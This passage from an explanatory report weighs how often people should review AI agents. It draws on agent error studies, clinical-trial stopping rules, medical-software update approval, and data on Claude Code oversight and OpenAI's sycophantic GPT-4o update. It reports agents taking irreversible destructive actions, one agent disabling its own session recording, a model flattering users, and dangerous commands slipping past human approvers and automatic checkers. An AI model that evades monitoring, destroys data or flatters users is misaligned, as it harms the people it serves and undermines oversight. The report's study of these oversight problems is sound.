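In the same runs, one wrong step often led to another. After a correct step, the agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time in software work and 5% of the time in computer work. After a wrong step, these figures rose to 40% and 58%. Runs with a mistake contained an average of about three wrong steps in software work and about eight in computer work. Reasoning and planning errors were the first mistake in 46% of the runs that went wrong, and many of the invalid commands that appeared later resulted from an earlier mistake.

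In about 84% of the failed software and computer runs, the last step looked correct, so a supervisor who read only the final entry would usually see nothing wrong. Reading back to find the first mistake would not always help either, because about 43% of failed runs had no single step at which they went wrong.

The runs provide little evidence that noticing a mistake leads an agent to repair it before the next review. In software work, agents went on to solve the task 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed their first mistake. In computer work, they did so 18% of the time when they had noticed it and 16% when they hadn't.

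Rahman and colleagues attribute the large difference between the two kinds of work to feedback. Software tests can reveal errors that the agent's reasoning missed and confirm that a repair worked. The computer tasks gave less of this feedback, so an agent could know that something was wrong without finding a way to fix it. This suggests that, between reviews, automatic checks on refunds and addresses may help the shop more than telling the agent to watch for its own errors.

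This evidence is only suggestive. AI judges decided whether an agent had noticed its mistake, and the researchers call the finding directional. Agents may also notice serious mistakes more easily than minor ones, so noticing could help even though the recovery rates are the same. A fair test would give agents the same mistake and point it out to only half of them.

The researchers also searched every run for unsafe actions and found 65. None was necessary for the task, and the agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases. About 75% were irreversible, and most destroyed files, data or databases. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. Every step had looked reasonable on its own, and the run passed its final check.

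Another agent stopped the program recording its session, and its run also passed. An evening review depends on that record, so the recording software should run where the agent can't switch it off. Searching for suspicious commands would have been a poor substitute for reading the log, because simple text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

The number of such actions is uncertain because the two AI judges disagreed more about safety than about most other questions. Their counts of runs that passed despite an irreversible, destructive action ranged from 3 to 14. Most of the runs came from models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which newer models have overtaken. The rate may differ for current agents and for agents doing other kinds of work.

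### The effect of the review interval on irreversible harm

None of these experiments both varied the time between human reviews and counted irreversible errors. The simulations of batched learning varied the number of reviews but had no irreversible errors. The analysis of agent runs found irreversible errors, but nobody reviewed the agents while they worked. The experiments with human experts used delays of seconds or steps, and none measured how a supervisor's accuracy changes as the log grows from 100 entries to 1,000.

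An experiment on review frequency appears feasible. Researchers could run the same agent on copies of a shop's systems, where the agent could not undo any damage but no real business would be harmed. A supervisor would review some copies every 100 decisions and others every 1,000, reading the same total amount under each schedule. Some agents would also need approval before risky actions, to separate the effect of frequent review from the effect of requiring approval.

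The runs that Rahman and colleagues studied contained about 76,000 steps, with roughly one irreversible unsafe action per 1,500 steps. If the shop's agent had the same rate on one schedule and half that rate on the other, the researchers would need about 70,000 decisions on each schedule, or 70 days of the shop's work, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more decisions if the errors came in clusters, and many more if the agent were already much safer.

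## Scheduled review in clinical trials, medical software and deployed AI

Clinical researchers reviewed results at planned dates long before AI developers did. In many large trials, a data monitoring board of independent experts examines the accumulating results while the doctors still don't know which treatment each patient is getting. If one treatment is clearly better, or is harming patients, the board can recommend stopping the trial early, and the sponsor usually agrees.

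Medical regulators now face similar questions about software that learns, and AI companies have started publishing figures on how people supervise their agents. Nobody assigned the review intervals in these fields at random, so the records are better evidence of how reviews go wrong than of which interval is best.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose a new drug works exactly as well as the old one. By the usual standard, researchers announce a difference if chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as theirs less than 5% of the time. If they test once, at the end of the trial, they have a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist. If they test at five equally spaced dates and stop as soon as one test finds a difference, that chance rises to about 14%. It rises to about 19% with ten tests and about 25% with 20, and with enough tests the error becomes almost certain.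 This happens because the gap between the two groups of patients fluctuates randomly as results come in, and each test is another opportunity to find it large enough to announce.

Five tests on five separate groups of patients would give a 23% chance of at least one false verdict. The figure for a single trial is lower because each look includes all the earlier results, so a trial with nothing unusual at one meeting will probably have nothing unusual at the next.

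Statisticians solve the problem by making each look harder to pass, so that the risks add up to 5% over the whole trial. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold at every look. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very strict and relaxes as evidence accumulates. The table gives the thresholds for five looks. A result passes if chance alone would produce a gap that large less often than the percentage shown.

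| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Chance of a false verdict over all five | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop a trial early than O'Brien and Fleming's rule does, but it sets a stricter threshold at the final analysis. For example, a final p-value of 0.03 would be significant under O'Brien and Fleming's rule but not under Pocock's.

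Both rules require the board to fix the number of looks in advance. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed that restriction in 1983. Under their method, the researchers decide before the trial starts how much of the 5% they may use by the time any given share of the data is in. A plan that resembles Pocock's rule uses 3.1 of the 5 percentage points by the time half the data is in, and one that resembles O'Brien and Fleming's uses 0.6. The board can then add or move a meeting, and the plan determines how strict the test must be on that date.

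The calculation assumes that the board doesn't base its meeting dates on the results. A board that calls an extra meeting when the drug seems to be working can exceed its error budget. The bandit learners described earlier could base their review dates on past results without this problem, because their proofs use very wide safety margins that allow for many looks.

These rules limit false verdicts. How often a board should meet to protect patients from a dangerous drug depends instead on how quickly harm could build up. Boards also often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, since continuing by mistake could injure more patients.

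### Finding faults and approving changes

The same arithmetic applies to the shop. Suppose its agent proposes an update every night, none of the updates is any good, and the supervisor approves each one that passes a test with a 5% error rate on fresh data. The chance of approving at least one bad update is 79% after 30 nightly reviews, compared with 19% after four weekly reviews.

To limit the chance to 5% for the month, the supervisor would need a threshold of about 0.17% each night. Each test would then need roughly 2.3 times as many complaints to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of the same size. A weekly test would include seven times as many complaints as a nightly one.

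More reviews are therefore not always safer, because a review that allows changes to be approved can introduce a new fault. Extra reviews that only check for faults can shorten the time a fault persists, but they take up the supervisor's time and produce some false alarms.

The shop could separate daily monitoring from the approval of new policies. The supervisor would read the log every evening and could stop the agent or restore the last approved policy, but would accept new policies only once a month. The policy would stay frozen in between, so each day's log would add to the evidence about the policy in use. This is an inference from the statistics, and the month is only an example. If the approved policy is badly flawed, waiting a month for a better one could do more harm than a hasty approval.

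### Bio-creep

A long series of approvals can lower standards even when every decision looks reasonable. Drug researchers discovered this problem, which they call "bio-creep", in trials that aim to show a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved, the standard can slip a little every time.

Software makes the problem worse because a company can produce updates quickly and cheaply. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) discusses ContaCT, a program that checks brain scans for blocked arteries and alerts a specialist. In its original evaluation, ContaCT found 87% of blockages (its *sensitivity*) and cleared 89% of unblocked scans (its *specificity*). Its maker might later want to retrain it on more scans.

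Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if it is better on at least one of these measures and not worse on the other by more than a set margin. They used a margin of 5 percentage points. In their first simulation, every proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the company alternated which measure got worse. Each update was acceptable by itself, but two in succession left the software 1.25 points worse on both.

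The researchers compared six policies for approving updates:

- *Fixed* never approves an update.
- *Blind* approves every update.
- *Baseline* compares each update with the original version.
- *Reset* compares each update with the version now in use.
- *BAC* compares each update with every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- *BABR* makes the same comparisons, but allows more errors when updates bring proven improvements.

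BAC works much like the budget that Lan and DeMets gave to trial boards. In the simulations, the policy was allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 review dates. Each test of an update uses part of this budget until the test falls outside the window. If all the tests took equal shares, each would have an error rate of about 1.25%, compared with 5% under Reset. A candidate could stay under consideration for several review dates, with Pocock-style limits on the repeated looks.

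The table shows sensitivity in three simulations, each repeated 50 times. Specificity followed a similar pattern.

| Policy | Updates get slowly worse: final sensitivity | Updates improve, then alternate between worse and better: final sensitivity | Updates come from retraining on more data: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
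| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

The first simulation showed clear bio-creep under Reset, which approved about nine updates across 200 review dates and lost more than 7 points of sensitivity. BAC approved about one update and lost 1 point.

However, the researchers designed the first simulation to expose this weakness. In the second, Reset did slightly better than BAC, and Baseline did worst of the four policies that test updates. Once the software had improved far beyond the original version, updates that made it much worse still passed a comparison with that version. The shop would have the same problem if it compared every update with the agent it first installed.

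Caution also delays improvement when updates are good. In the third simulation, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity above 95%, but Blind got there sooner, and its average sensitivity over the whole run was almost 10 points higher than BAC's. The best policy therefore depends on how good the proposed updates are, which a regulator doesn't know beforehand.

BAC also depends on stable conditions. In another simulation, the ranking of the versions kept changing, so a bad update could temporarily look better. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for software that was never updated. Every version's performance rose and fell during the run, and the final figures exaggerate the difference, but BAC's average sensitivity was also lower, at 68.7% against 71.2%.

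If the limit on bad approvals applied over a window that never closed, the budget for them would never refill. Each new test would get a smaller share, and useful approvals would become very rare. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that human experts could do a thorough analysis every couple of years, while an automatic policy approves updates in between.

That is a two-layer review schedule, but the interval of a couple of years is only a suggestion. The simulations had no human experts, and their review dates were abstract steps that could stand for days or months.

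### Approving updates when patients change

A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), drops the assumption that conditions stay the same. Hospitals adopt new practices, the mix of patients shifts, and doctors change their behaviour as they come to trust or distrust the software.

Feng's method keeps a large family of approval policies, from very cautious to very optimistic, and at each review gives more weight to those that would have performed well so far. It can also decline to make a prediction and leave the case to a doctor. Each refusal has a fixed loss, δ, on a scale where the worst prediction has a loss of 1.

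Feng proves that, whatever updates the company proposes, the average loss stays below δ + ε, where ε is a margin chosen in advance. If δ is 0.10 and ε is 0.02, the average loss is at most 0.12 even if every update is useless, because the method can decline them. In the simulations, the method learned to decline more often when performance often dropped, and to approve good updates quickly when conditions were stable.

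The proof assumes a limit, V, on how much conditions can change from one review to the next, so V depends on the review interval. In the simplest case, the expected loss of any version of the software can rise by at most V between two reviews. If conditions can add at most 0.001 to the loss each day, V is 0.001 with daily review and about 0.03 with monthly review. (The conversion from days to V is derived in this report.) A company that reviews less often must either accept a larger margin or decline more cases.

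Feng's guarantee covers average loss, so it does not rule out an individual fatal error. It also requires correct answers for a representative sample of patients at every review. A hospital may have to wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer, and reviewing more often doesn't shorten that wait.

### Changes that regulators approve in advance

When Feng and colleagues wrote their first paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" medical software, which could not learn after approval. Each later update needed its own review. The agency now lets a company submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make the described changes without a new application for each.

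The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a change control plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. For example, a company that makes stroke-detection software might propose to retrain it on scans from new hospitals and release a new version only if it reaches a stated accuracy on a fixed set of test scans. The guidance also covers labelling and quality-control duties. Some changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

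The human review takes place before the first update and covers the procedure for all later ones. This saves the regulator a great deal of work but makes the comparison specified in the plan very important. A plan that tests each version only against the previous one is equivalent to the Reset policy, so it could permit bio-creep. Requiring a fixed minimum accuracy would limit the total decline. Restricting the kinds of change also helps, because Feng and colleagues assumed that a company may propose any update, including harmful ones.

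Other regulators may follow the same approach. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized a document on how agencies could adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists. The rules for generative AI are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it and asked for comments on topics including monitoring after release. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice.

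The EU AI Act has a similar provision for systems it classes as high-risk. A provider must have such a system assessed before sale and again after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn after sale does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documents for the first assessment.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

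The American and European rules show that regulators will accept updates without individual review if they know beforehand what may change. The rules provide no evidence about the safest interval between updates. Each company proposes changes to suit its own device, so devices with frequent updates may differ from those with rare updates in many other ways.

### Language models updated from use

AI companies have sometimes updated models much faster than medical regulators would allow. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), from Anthropic, describes a roughly weekly cycle. Paid workers talked with the best available models and chose the better of two replies. The researchers used these choices to retrain both the model and the system that scored its replies, and the workers then talked with the retrained model.

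Fresh feedback was useful because workers could judge kinds of replies that earlier models had rarely produced. To check this, the researchers compared two models trained on equal amounts of feedback. Workers preferred the one trained partly on feedback about newer models' replies. The experiment shows that repeated rounds help, but it didn't compare weekly rounds with daily or monthly ones. It also took place before public release, when a bad week did little harm.

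A much shorter cycle is possible when people judge the output as part of their ordinary work. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor, the company that makes it, trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting enough responses for the next round took 1.5 to 2 hours. A bad version could annoy many programmers in that time, but each programmer sees a suggestion before accepting it and can reject it in a moment. This is close to the low-stakes condition, in which average performance is what matters.

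A general chatbot can go wrong in more ways. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Before a release, it ran automatic tests and safety tests, asked experts to try the model, and gave the new version to a small share of users.

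The update of April 25, 2025 passed these checks. Automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company released the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

One of the changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that several changes had each looked beneficial separately but might together have made the model sycophantic. As with bio-creep, a reviewer could approve each change and still end up with a worse system, although here the changes came in one update instead of a long series.

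A longer interval between updates would not have helped OpenAI if the tests still had no measure of sycophancy. Frequent checks after the release did help, because they let the company see the problem within days and restore the earlier version. The episode supports separating fault-finding from approval, although it is only one case and became famous because it went wrong.

### How long people leave agents alone

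When Anthropic studied its coding agent Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Only the very longest turns were getting much longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

The increase was steady and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that the models could already have worked alone for longer, and that users gave them more freedom as trust grew. Among the company's own staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

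Experienced users stop approving each action and instead interrupt more often. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), while requests for approval made up 11%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical details or corrections (32%).

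Most of these check-ins are triggered by events rather than scheduled. They resemble the queries in the mentor theorems more than the evening review, but nothing guarantees that the agent asks at the right moments. Anthropic notes that the agent may ask some unnecessary questions and may fail to stop when it should.

Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks. Among agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a human when none was involved. But customers may review the finished work later, which Anthropic can't see.

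These records show how long people choose to leave agents alone, but not whether longer intervals cause more or fewer errors. Users chose their own settings and tasks, and only those satisfied enough to continue reached 750 sessions. The nursing-home study compared each home with itself, whereas Anthropic compared groups of users with different amounts of experience, who may also do different work.

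### What people catch when they approve actions

Frequent approval is useful only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring.

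Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker missed, so having people read every request in addition to using the checker would have reduced the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop. But testers who click quickly also get through more requests, so they may be overrepresented among those who saw the command late. Anthropic doesn't state whether it chose the command's position at random, which would help show which explanation is right.

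The testers may also have cared less than a shop owner would, because the environment was artificial and they had nothing of their own to lose. But there is similar evidence from ordinary use. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole piece of work.

People may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them. A plan also contains more decisions to object to, and many rejections may reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a concern about danger. Still, the difference suggests that the shop's supervisor would do better with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones. In an evening queue of 1,600 approvals, the larger of the two earlier estimates, almost all would come after the fiftieth, while a queue of eight would end well before that point.

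In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic checker the default for most individual users of Claude Code. The checker examines each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. This is an adaptive review schedule in this report's terms, because the agent has to return to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, perhaps according to the risk of the task, and because it excludes sessions that the safety system never flagged.

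All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to approve actions every few steps won't make them safe, but emphasizes the 11% of dangerous commands that the checker let through. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions for important changes to live systems.

Automatic checks make longer unattended runs practical, and some organizations already review agents' work almost daily. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has their finished code ready for people to review in the morning. Anthropic's account includes no error rates, so it shows that the schedule is workable but not that it is safe. It also concerns proposed code changes, which people can reject before anyone uses them.

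### Official guidance on batch review

The most explicit international statement on batch review comes from the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. The tenth, on human oversight, states that people can't approve every action in a long chain and lists batch review as one form of oversight, alongside approval before an action, live monitoring and AI-assisted oversight.

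The principle sets no review interval. It recommends matching human decisions to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the actions, and relaxing approval requirements only after an agent has proved reliable. The organization using the agent chooses the combination of methods. The report also warns about approval fatigue, and that attackers might deliberately tire reviewers with harmless-looking requests.

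Bengio and colleagues cite Singapore's framework for agents, which gives four triggers for requiring approval before an action: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Irreversibility and unusual behaviour correspond roughly to the irreversible errors and unfamiliar inputs in the mentor theorems.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues for automatic monitoring that can stop an agent while it works. The need is greatest when the stakes are high, when actions can't be undone, and when the agent has memory and a free choice of tools. Such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm people with alarms or miss serious failures.

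The report's examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages. A shop's complaints agent issues refunds and sends emails all day. Under this guidance, the evening review could still judge the quality of the agent's decisions, but something else would have to check the refunds and emails before they went out.
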